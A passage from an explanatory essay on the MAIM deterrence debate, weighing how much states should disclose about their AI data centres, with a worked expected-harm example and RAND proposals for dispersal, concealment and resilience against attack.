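Openness has a similar drawback. A government that shows a rival what its data centres do makes a mistaken attack less likely, but also reveals where its most valuable work is. Mueller writes that transparency can reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack. He notes that AI facilities could also be attacked in a war about something else, such as Taiwan. A state that had kept every agreement about AI might then regret sharing the information.

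An example with invented numbers shows when disclosure is worthwhile. Without it, a country has a 3% chance each year of suffering a mistaken attack, which would do 50 units of harm. Disclosure cuts the chance to 1%, so it saves

(0.03 − 0.01) × 50 = 1 unit a year

In a war over something else, the rival would do 40 units of harm to the country's AI facilities without the disclosed information and 70 units with it. If q is the yearly chance of such a war, disclosure adds an expected 30 × q units of harm a year. It is worthwhile if q is below 1 ÷ 30, or about 3.3%. Two countries should therefore disclose a lot if they are unlikely to fight and less if they expect a war, even though countries that expect a war are the most likely to misread each other.

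Governments can improve these terms by choosing what to disclose. The existence and approximate size of the largest sites are mostly public already, so confirming them reveals little. The sensitive information is which site does which work. An inspection that reported only that no site was breaking the rules would reassure a rival without showing which sites matter most. But if inspectors found a forbidden project, their report could serve as a target list, so a state with something to hide would have a strong reason to keep them out.

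Delaying reports also helps. A report on where training took place last quarter can show that a country kept its promises, but it would be a poor guide to where smaller workloads are now, because they move. The delay protects the largest runs less, since few sites can host them and the next one may well use the same campus.

Some versions of MAIM would require governments not only to disclose information but also to stay vulnerable. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would support the standoff, so that rivals can see into AI projects and have less need for physical attacks. But criminals and other governments could see in too. Mueller also doubts that the United States could easily make itself vulnerable, because its AI industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and is mostly privately owned.

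### Resilience instead of sabotage

RAND's later proposals would make AI development harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever leads the race. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI development. He would support the promise with better intelligence and spare capacity, and would disperse and conceal parts of the AI infrastructure.

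Mazarr thinks the case for MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption and say that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation. That is fair given how MAIM is defined, but it removes much of the reassurance that the comparison with MAD seemed to offer.

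Multi-site training and copies of checkpoints in other regions fit the RAND proposals well, because they reduce what an attacker can achieve without directly threatening anyone. Concealment fits less clearly, because it would make attacks more difficult but also make false alarms more likely. Mazarr's plan also depends on his view that superintelligence will arrive gradually. If a single breakthrough gave one country a decisive lead, dispersal would protect that country's project, and concealment would leave its rivals with less warning.
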